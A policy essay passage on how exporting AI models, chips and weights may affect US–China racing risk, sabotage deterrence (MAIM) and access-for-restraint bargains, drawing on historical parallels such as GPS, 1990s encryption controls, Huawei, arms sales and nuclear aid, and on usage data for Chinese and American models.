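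The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states, and it measures how bad the rival's victory would be compared with a shared disaster. They assume e is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than share a disaster.

A simplified calculation shows why a laggard might rush. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, which costs it e. If it rushes, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise still loses. Rushing is better when

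e × (w + d) > d

If w is 0.3 and d is 0.1, an enmity of 0.8 makes the left side 0.32, and the laggard rushes. An enmity of 0.2 makes it 0.08, so the laggard waits. A laggard that is very far behind also waits, even with an enmity of 0.8, because lowering w to 0.01 with d unchanged makes the left side 0.088.

Stafford and colleagues model a race between a leader and a laggard, and compare it to one in which the laggard has caught up. If the states are bitter rivals and the laggard has a decent chance of winning, catching up makes the race safer, because the former laggard can get the same performance at lower risk. In one example, a laggard using its best version runs an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, but once it has caught up it can get the same capability at a 1% risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because a state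 that had held back starts to deploy.

An export that helps a rival catch up, through distillation or published weights, could either calm the rival or tempt it. The best Chinese open models trail by several months, so China looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. If Beijing also sees an American victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, the model implies that helping China catch up would lower the risk. That conclusion depends on a level of enmity that nobody has measured and that is hard to express in the model's units.

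American exports could also widen the gap by taking customers and revenue from Chinese firms. In this model, a moderate loss of revenue could be the worst outcome, because it would leave a rival that is behind but still able to gamble. A loss large enough to make the rival give up would be safer, but lost sales alone probably wouldn't have that effect, because a government that treats AI as a security matter can replace them with subsidies.

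Stafford and colleagues say that other countries might sometimes make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. But they warn against a general rule, and think that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy a particular technology may work better. In their model, enmity is the only factor for which an increase never lowers the risk. An export that a rival government sees as encirclement could raise enmity without changing the gap between leader and laggard.

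### Sharing safety, sharing information and adding racers

Exporters can also share safety methods, but in the race model a small safety improvement can make a disaster more likely. When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, the states can settle on not deploying it. Below about 17%, they always deploy it. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance of a disaster over the whole race. At high enmity, states are more often already willing to deploy their riskiest versions, and in those cases safety improvements lower the chance of disaster. This is a reason to share large safety advances between moderate rivals and to be careful about sharing small ones.

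An exported AI model also reveals something about its maker's ability, which a laboratory can otherwise hide. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related formal model to compare states that know each other's capabilities with states that know only their own. Open information can lead rivals to compete less if it shows they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically to win if it shows they are close. On balance, open information is safer, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. An exported AI model gives only partial information, because laboratories may hold stronger models that they haven't released.

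Exports of chips and weights could also add competitors to the race. Stafford and colleagues extended their model to three states and found the same pattern. They also found that at moderate levels of enmity, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. They still suspect that extra competitors raise the risk in a close race, because each state has less chance of reaching the safe version first.

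All of these results depend on a race that somebody can win outright. If the lead in AI keeps changing hands, losing matters less and a laggard has less reason to gamble. The only direct test of the laggard's behaviour is a game played by people, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. This supports the direction of the effect in individuals, but governments may behave differently because they have advisers, rivals at home and much more to lose.

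### Sabotage when one state nears a decisive lead

In the race model, a laggard can only rush or wait, but a real one could also attack the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would threaten such an attack if a rival came close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

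*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and his co-authors named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every rival and even undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well, but they could damage its work, because frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, the chip supply is fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. Each superpower can therefore threaten the other's project, first with cyberattacks and eventually with strikes on data centres, and the threat should hold both back.

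The main warning sign in this argument is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A lead of a few months could then become too large for anyone to close.

Wide access matters to this argument because the motive for sabotage is the size of the gap. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not give the United States supremacy, and that China has little reason to attack if its own AI stays nearly as good. Delaney splits the argument into three claims and gives each a probability:

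- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets there alone (70%).
- China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States then backs down and does not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of the joint slowdown that supporters of MAIM want. The more important figure for stability is the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is about 17% on the same numbers. If wide access halved the probability of the first claim, both chances would also halve, to about 13% and 8% respectively. People who mainly fear war would welcome that change, though those who think AI development is dangerously fast might regret the loss of restraint. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and nothing has happened yet that would test them.

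The form of access matters a great deal. Selling hosted models to hospitals in Brazil does nothing to close the gap between the United States and China. Publishing the weights of American models would narrow it, although Delaney points out that China might still fall behind with identical models because it has fewer chips. Even then, American laboratories could be using a stronger, unpublished model for their own research, and a rival would fear that one. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state with weak domestic AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Access to slightly older weights might not reassure it.

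If the United States exported whole data centres and trained leading models in the Gulf, a rival that wanted to stop the training would have to strike a third country. Delaney lists siting data centres away from cities and military bases among the measures for people who favour deterrence through the threat of such strikes. An importer negotiating for a data centre may want to ask about its location.

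### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Many critics doubt that states could see the AI development they are supposed to deter. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compares AI with nuclear weapons and finds unclear red lines, limited visibility, and attacks that are hard to trace. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also doubts that sabotage could stop progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is misleading because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas sabotage stops a project before it succeeds. They think a state can therefore fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, and that vague red lines can deter, as they do for cyberattacks on power grids.

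That reply addresses the tracing of attacks better than it addresses visibility. A saboteur still has to know that a project is close to a decisive lead, and a laboratory can run its best model in private. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the recursion would take months or years in most projections, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.

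Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues object that the threat may not deter at all, because a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, and so may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that escalating threats would still make the racing state spend money on protecting its sites and would expose its intentions. This seems right, but the result they describe is a slower, more hostile race that the rest of the world would have to live through.

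*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. The paper also expects any such regime to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Chip exports would probably shorten its life further, since each new site would also need to be monitored. The paper accepts that an open race also raises the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize this point, saying that most complaints about MAIM are really about the race.

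### Trading access for restraint

States could also use access to reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a leader that shares some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race for the most dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty centers on a similar bargain, in which nuclear states help others with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons.

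A leader can get a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge, even when offering payments would fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

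Hosted access looks more like the payment, because a customer may use it for years without getting closer to building its own model. Weights, chips and technical knowledge are more like the shared discoveries. So an exporter state that prefers hosted sales because it can withdraw them is choosing the form of access that reassures a rival least.

The bargain also works only when the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. When the everyday benefits of AI and the prize for winning are both high, the laggard must be close enough that the leader wants a deal. Under some conditions it must not be too close either, presumably because a state that expects to win has little reason to give up. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can work even when monitoring is imperfect, but they leave open how to measure the amount of research shared. They suggest, among other options, that the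 leader share everything up to a certain date. Regularly publishing the weights of older models would roughly do this.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small processor to AI chips that could provide verifiable information about what the chip has done and will do. This would make monitoring easier, because a state could show that it was keeping to an agreed limit on training without opening its data centres to a rival.

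The design has to satisfy governments that expect each other to cheat. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, so that a chip locks if the two processors give conflicting results, and that inspectors could examine a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would detect a batch of 1,000 tampered devices 63% of the time. The system does not exist yet and would need an international body to run it. Aarne and Petrie also warn that one bloc could hide a flaw in a processor's licensing mechanism and use it to restrict another bloc's chips, giving the supplier another way to cut off importers.

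## Historical comparisons: satellites, encryption, telecoms, arms and nuclear aid

States have exported and withheld sensitive technology for decades, and past cases show how buyers and rivals reacted. Satellite navigation is the closest of these cases to hosted AI, because one country ran a service that the rest of the world relied on but could not control.

### GPS and the systems built to replace it

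The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and also provided a signal for civilians everywhere. Until 2000 it made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability, so that its own forces would benefit most. Europe, China and Russia all spent billions on their own systems, even though GPS was free to use.

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed a European satellite navigation system. The Commission argued that without one, Europe would not control a service on which its transport safety depended. A near-monopolist could start charging, and Europe could not build an alternative quickly. European firms would also struggle to compete in a market that the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. The Commission had explored joint development, but the United States would not share control of GPS, mainly for military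 reasons. The Commission estimated that Galileo would cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion, but the initial constellation cost about €10 billion.

American officials found it hard to believe that Europe feared a cut-off. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, put the likelihood that Washington would switch off GPS for Europe at "nil" and wrote that many Americans therefore suspected a commercial motive. But an importer can reasonably pay for a backup, even if a cut-off is unlikely, when the damage would be large enough, and by 1999 aircraft, ships and banks were starting to rely on the signal.

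Washington first argued that Europe didn't need Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals could interfere with a new American military signal. Lewis thinks Washington wrongly assumed that these ministries had as much say over civilian projects as the Pentagon had at home. Lewis also thinks such appeals often backfire when they seem heavy-handed. A column in Satellite Today (2002) likewise said that American objections strengthened Europe's resolve.

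Washington also made a concession by ending its degradation of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, six years before its own deadline. Lewis attributes this partly to a fear that the practice was encouraging other countries to build rival systems. The concession left Europe's main worry in place, because Clinton added in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that the United States had shown it could deny GPS region by region. The government decided only in 2007 to buy satellites without the degradation feature, according to its page on *Selective Availability*. Europe had launched its first Galileo satellite two years earlier.

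By 2003 American officials had accepted that they could not stop Galileo. The 2004 agreement protected the American military signal and gave both systems a common civilian signal structure. It made the two services compatible and repaired the alliance. Lewis doubts that an earlier offer to share the running of GPS would have been enough, because Europe also wanted to show that it could operate in space independently.

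China's rival to GPS, BeiDou, developed more slowly, partly because GPS was free. Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014), in *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*, found that in the 1980s and 1990s some Chinese leaders saw no need to replace a free service. A shortage of money also contributed to the delay.

A military scare may have changed their minds. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* reports a retired Chinese military official's account of missile launches near Taiwan in 1996. The first missile hit its target, but the army lost track of the second and third, which the official blamed on the United States denying it GPS. Semafor's *US-China space race intensifies* (2026) treats the denial as fact. *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) calls it alleged, which is safer because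 the account comes from one side. But if Chinese commanders believed the United States had denied them GPS, that belief could have affected the BeiDou programme even if the United States had done nothing.

BeiDou gained users slowly. In 2010, GPS still had 95% of China's market for satellite receivers, and in 2012 BeiDou had 120,000 users on a system designed for 800,000. It reached global coverage in 2020, 34 years after work began, by Pollpeter and colleagues' count. By then China, which had built BeiDou to escape American control, was also exporting it. A 2013 partnership with Thailand provided more than $300 million in projects for disaster relief, power and transport. At the time, a BeiDou expert at Wuhan University hoped that other countries would follow and that American power in the region would shrink, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in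 PRC Space Navigation*. In 2015 China signed a memorandum with Iran, an American adversary, that included ground stations there.

Russia's GLONASS shows that a state can build a substitute for GPS that few people use. Kassianova (2011), in *GLONASS Problems and Challenges*, describes how the system fell from 24 working satellites in 1995 to six about five years later. The Russian government then rebuilt it, spending up to $2.3 billion between 2008 and 2010, and required state-owned vehicles to carry compatible receivers. Many devices that supposedly supported both systems used only GPS. A smartphone that officials presented as a Russian iPhone was made in a Chinese factory and used GPS by default.

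Manufacturers did more than governments to end dependence on GPS. Once rival signals existed, chipmakers added them to the same receivers, and SatNews (2020) reported that receivers that read several systems were the norm by 2020. Because users of these receivers don't have to choose one supplier, a system's market share is a poor measure of its owner's influence. The head of a Chinese industry association put BeiDou's share across the countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme at 58%, according to Diario UNO's *La industria de navegación satelital apunta a un nuevo hito*. If the receivers behind that figure also read GPS, Beijing would gain little by switching off BeiDou. It may have more leverage where a railway or port relies on extra accuracy from Chinese ground stations.

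GPS resembles hosted AI in that the supplier keeps the working system and can withdraw the service. An AI supplier can be more selective, because it can close one customer's account, while GPS broadcasts to everyone in range. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when two American models went offline in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in response to much less serious concerns about GPS.

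The comparison with GPS is weaker on cost and time. Europe and China needed decades to replace GPS, whereas the best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. But a navigation system remains useful for decades once it works, while a country that trains its own model must keep paying to stay close. The American government could also give GPS away because taxpayers funded it, but Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies that have to charge foreign customers. Chinese open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to the free GPS signal, and they may likewise weaken the case for other countries to build their own.

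Europe also tried a cheaper measure, EGNOS, a network that improved the accuracy of GPS. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* calls it "a patch, not a solution", because it still needed the American satellites. A ministry that builds its own applications on a foreign hosted model likewise still depends on the foreign provider.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption software was far easier to copy than a satellite system. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and software firms that wanted quick export approval generally had to limit their products to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all. Netscape, the leading browser company, offered Americans 128-bit keys and most foreign users 40-bit ones. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers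 to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days.

Foreign buyers could find stronger encryption products outside the United States. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American software also spread abroad despite US export rules, including Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, soon after its publication in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code as books, which the rules let them export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program.

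American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and civil liberties groups challenged the rules in court. The government raised the limits in stages and in January 2000 removed most restrictions on ordinary commercial products. The controls had probably delayed strong encryption for foreigners who used whatever came with their browser, but they did little to stop a government or a determined criminal. The same imbalance appears in Commey's model of withholding. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak export-grade keys introduced under the controls, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers, including those of Americans, into using them.

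Published model weights can be copied as easily as PGP, so a government that tried to recall them would fail for the same reasons. Frontier models are much harder to recreate, however, because training one takes huge amounts of computing power, while a few skilled programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Controls on AI therefore have a better chance of delaying a capable rival than controls on encryption did. Hosted access also helps the controlling state, because a company can close a user's account but could not delete a copy of Netscape from a foreign computer. Good encryption stays secure for decades, whereas a stolen or smuggled model is out of date within a year.

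### Huawei and 5G

In the case of 5G mobile networks, China was the exporter, and the United States tried to persuade other countries not to buy its equipment. Huawei, a private Chinese company, was the largest supplier. Washington warned that Chinese law could force Huawei to spy on its customers or disrupt their networks. Huawei said it would not.

Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. Britain received the same warnings but decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's chip supply by requiring foreign factories that used American tools to get a licence before making chips Huawei had designed. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with replacement chips. In July the British government ordered operators to remove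 Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected the change to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, mostly because it could no longer get the best chips for its phones. By 2024 its revenue was 862 billion yuan, close to the 891 billion of 2020. The research firm Dell'Oro Group estimated that Huawei still held around 30% of the world telecoms equipment market, because China and many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East kept buying from it. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced chip made in China. American pressure led several allies to switch suppliers and set back Huawei's growth by several years, but it also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips.

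The chip rule offers the best parallel with AI, since Washington can weaken a Chinese model supplier without persuading its customers to leave. But AI customers can often switch suppliers more easily. British operators had to send engineers to masts to remove equipment, while an office that rents a Chinese model may only need to change a few lines of software and retest. That makes AI customers easier both to win back and to lose again.

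A supplier keeps less control over a telecoms network than over hosted AI, but more than over a downloaded model. A Huawei network keeps running if Huawei stops cooperating, but it gradually loses updates and spare parts. American motives are also easier to question in AI than in 5G. No American firm sold a full range of 5G radio equipment, so allies that dropped Huawei mostly bought from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland, whereas a country that Washington persuades to drop a Chinese model will probably buy an American one.

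### Open-source software

In the 1990s, software companies feared that free, openly published programs would destroy their profits. Taboga makes the comparison with open-weight AI in a study of stock-market reactions to Chinese models, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Free and paid software ended up coexisting profitably, and Taboga gives four reasons:

- Free software suited organisations with their own engineers, while most others wanted a finished product and someone to call when it failed.
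- Companies moved into hosting, security, databases and support.
- Free components made new products cheaper to build, so demand for everything else grew.
- Large firms adopted the free software themselves. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, now supports it on its cloud, and Amazon built a business on free programs it did not own.

Some firms still lost badly. Sun Microsystems, which sold expensive servers with its own operating system, lost customers to Linux on cheap machines, and Oracle bought it in 2010. Taboga concludes that profits moved towards whoever controlled a bottleneck, such as infrastructure or the customer relationship.

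If AI follows this pattern, the country that publishes a popular model may not be the one that profits from it. An American cloud company could earn more from renting out computers to run a Chinese model than the Chinese developer earns from publishing it. China might gain goodwill and influence over standards, while the United States kept the ability to cut off access to the computers running the model.

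Software and AI models are most alike in how much control a supplier keeps after export. In 2019 the code-hosting company GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions, but code that people had already downloaded kept working, as downloaded model weights would.

The comparison with Linux is less reliable on cost. Volunteers and companies can improve Linux a little at a time, and it runs on almost any computer. Taboga points out that open weights are corporate products of expensive training runs, released for strategic reasons, so their supply depends on a few firms' plans. A large model also needs costly chips every time somebody uses it. Free weights therefore cover a smaller share of the total cost than free software did, which strengthens the position of data centre owners.

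### Do arms sales buy influence?

Statistical studies of arms transfers cover many more cases and examine whether a supplier can get a buyer to do what it wants, which is close to the question about AI. In *Arms as Influence* (1994), John Sislin collected 191 American attempts to use arms transfers to influence a recipient between 1950 and 1992, and judged that fewer than half had succeeded. The sample contains only open or recorded attempts, so it would miss buyers that changed their policy in advance to avoid trouble and cases in which Washington didn't try because it expected to fail.

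A later study, *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011) by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, found that more American military aid went with less cooperation with the United States from 1990 to 2004, with a few exceptions. Cooperative recipients also tended to receive less aid afterwards. One explanation is that Washington gives most to the countries whose support it most needs, and those countries know it. Because uncooperative countries may attract more aid in the first place, the study used a model that estimates how aid and cooperation affect each other. This reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect but can't eliminate it.

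Pakistan shows how a cut-off can fail. In 1990 the United States stopped delivering F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, because of its nuclear programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 anyway and developed a new fighter with China.

Arms transfers can also affect the risk of war. Oliver Pamp and colleagues, in *The Build-up of Coercive Capacities* (2018), studied 137 countries from 1953 to 2013 and found that importing major weapons made civil war more likely to start where conditions already favoured conflict, but did not cause civil wars by itself. The study concerns wars within states, so it offers little evidence about rivalry between the United States and China.

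Advanced weapons tie the buyer to a supplier through spare parts and training, and hosted models do so through daily access. An air force without spare parts loses the use of its aircraft over months, which gives both governments time to negotiate, while closing an AI account takes effect immediately. A buyer of fighters is also committed for decades and has few sellers to choose from. If the United States won fewer than half of its disputes with such customers, it would probably do worse with an office that can switch models in a week, unless that office needs the leading model for a task no other model can do.

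### Does civilian nuclear aid lead to weapons?

Nuclear assistance is a test of whether sharing a technology for peaceful purposes leads to more nuclear-armed states. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they later faced serious military threats. Fuhrmann argues that having trained scientists and working facilities makes a bomb seem cheaper and more achievable to a government that feels threatened.

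In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig counted only sensitive help, such as weapons-grade material, plants that produce it, or weapon designs. States that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but ordinary civilian help had no clear effect. Fuhrmann's main result concerns starting a weapons programme, while Kroenig's concerns finishing one. Civilian help could plausibly tempt a government to start a programme without bringing it much closer to a weapon.

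In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig found that states tend to give sensitive nuclear help to enemies of their own enemies and to countries where they could not easily use military force. A supplier with troops or bases nearby loses more if the recipient becomes a nuclear power. If the same logic applies to AI, a state with little military reach should be more willing to spread powerful models, because a better-armed third country limits the United States more than it limits the supplier.

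Critics have found these results fragile. By the usual count, only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so the results depend heavily on a few cases. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan, in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), warned that researchers disagree about which countries had programmes and when those programmes began. Mark Bell, in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), found that most factors in this literature were poor predictors of cases left out of the analysis.

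Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Miller thinks two effects offset the technical benefits. Such programmes attract closer attention from foreign intelligence services, and they depend on outside suppliers who can punish a country that seeks a bomb. Both sides of the debate still accept that civilian programmes add to a country's technical ability.

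Transferring weights, chips and training methods is the closest AI parallel to sensitive nuclear assistance, while subscribing to a hosted model is more like buying electricity from a foreign reactor. Miller's first restraint weakens once a country can download a model, because an intelligence agency can photograph a reactor from space but may never learn that a ministry is running a copy of Kimi K3. The second lasts only while the country still needs the supplier's chips or its next model.

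Comparing AI exports with nuclear aid is harder still because AI may be much quicker to repurpose. A government usually needs years to turn a civilian reactor programme into a bomb, which gives other states time to notice and respond. Switching an AI model from defending networks to attacking them may take only new instructions. Nuclear material, however, doesn't become obsolete, and a state that has built a bomb keeps its deterrent after its supplier leaves, whereas a state that has only downloaded this year's model will need another one to keep up.

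## Usage data: whose AI models other countries use

A supplier can gain a hold over foreign users only after they adopt its models, and the available measures of adoption differ widely. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, estimated that American services drew about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025. In late November 2026, about two thirds of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, went to Chinese models, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), which explains how Microsoft measures AI use, notes "a significant lack of consistent, population-wide data" for individual countries.

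### Visits to chatbot websites

Wang and Siler-Evans of the RAND Corporation used estimates from Similarweb, a company that infers web traffic from a sample of devices. They tracked seven American and thirteen Chinese services in 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025. Monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion to 8.2 billion.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning tasks. Visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%. Visits to American services and to other Chinese services kept growing steadily, so DeepSeek seems to have mostly added traffic rather than taken it from rivals. By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 6%, because visits to Chinese services had dropped by about a third since February and American traffic had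 grown. Chinese services still had roughly 490 million visits in August, more than three times as many as in December 2024.

The Chinese share rose in all 135 countries. Between January and August 2025 it exceeded 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. In Yemen it rose from 5.1% in 2024 to 35.3%, and in the United States from 0.4% to 4.4%. The 6% includes visits from China, so it overstates how much of the world's chatbot traffic Chinese firms won abroad.

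Website data leave out phone apps, copies that people run on their own machines, and requests that software sends directly to a model through an API (application programming interface). The API gap is large, since API sales make up about 28% of OpenAI's revenue and 85% of Anthropic's, according to figures cited by Wang and Siler-Evans. Leaving out local copies probably undercounts the use of Chinese models more than American ones, because the leading American models weren't available to download. App figures partly support the visit count. In June 2025, people had installed DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as the ChatGPT and Google Gemini apps combined.

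### Telemetry from people's devices

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised data that devices send back to it, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in the period counts as a user. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people were users, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st with 33.0%.

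Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. For the same period, AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reported shares of about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, and between 11% and 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Use was low in Europe and North America and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

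A high market share can mean few users where overall AI use is low, as AP notes it was in Belarus and Cuba. If 16.2% of a country's working-age people used AI, the average for the Global South, and DeepSeek held 12% of its market, only about 2% of working-age people would be using DeepSeek.

Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek holds 89% of the Chinese market also looks odd. Wang and Siler-Evans found that other Chinese chatbots kept growing through 2025, which is hard to reconcile with such a high share unless Microsoft's data capture few of those chatbots. Microsoft also sells access to American models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments see Chinese competition. Its figures are most useful for ranking countries by their use of DeepSeek, and that ranking broadly agrees with the website data.

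### Downloads and derived models

BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* repeats an analysis from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI of open-model downloads from Hugging Face. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. The other two-thirds or so went to models from other countries or from developers the analysis did not assign to either country. BestHub also reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one, which is then given further training for a particular purpose.

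On 11 August 2026, four of the top five models on Hugging Face's trending list had links to Chinese companies, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. A trending list measures recent attention, which a new release can attract for just a week.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. An automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, while a bank may download it once and serve a million customers. Someone may also download a model and never run it. The share of derived models is more informative because fine-tuning takes effort, so it shows which models developers think are worth building on.

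### Tokens and spending on OpenRouter

OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process. For the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, Global Times counted 34.25 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the rankings and 9.17 trillion for American ones. For the week of 23 to 29 November, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported 165.94 trillion and 13.94 trillion, and said Chinese models had led for 31 weeks in a row (*【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*, 2026).

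That ratio of nearly twelve to one covers only the top nine models. The platform handled 252 trillion tokens that week, about 72 trillion of them through models outside the top nine. If American models handled all of those, the Chinese lead would shrink to about two to one. The Chinese share was therefore at least 66%, but the twelve-to-one ratio is the most favorable measure of the Chinese lead. A single model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, handled 100 trillion tokens, or 40% of the platform's traffic, up from 65 trillion the week before.

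Chinese models' rise on OpenRouter took about a year. In the week ending 24 November 2025, OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens and had one Chinese model in its top nine, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). Free offers don't explain the growth, because free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic by JDN's calculations in *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

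Companies in the United States, which exports the most capable models, have also increased their use of Chinese models. These models' share of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to as much as 46% in 2026, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, which draws on CNBC's reporting. By July 2026 the share was about 58%, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

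OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. Yicai Global notes that the platform's figures exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers, consumer apps and websites. JDN found that OpenAI never led the monthly ranking in a year of data, probably because its customers buy from it directly. Companies sign up to OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, so they are the most likely to choose whatever is cheapest that month. News reports often leave out this limitation. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presented the peak share of Chinese open models in OpenRouter's 2025 data as a share of "total global use".

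*The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker), by OpenRouter's head of insights, reports that open-weight models carried about 60% of the platform's weekly tokens in late September 2026 but took only 26% of spending. Customers therefore paid, on average, over four times as much per token for closed models. About two thirds of the open-weight tokens ran on Chinese models. If those cost the same per token as other open models, Chinese open models took about 17% of spending on the platform. Yicai Global also reports that Chinese developers are struggling to turn traffic into income and that foreign rivals remain strong in high-value tasks.

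Spending on the whole platform is also small. Walker gives an average price of 14 cents per million tokens and a weekly volume of 164 trillion tokens, which implies about $23 million a week.

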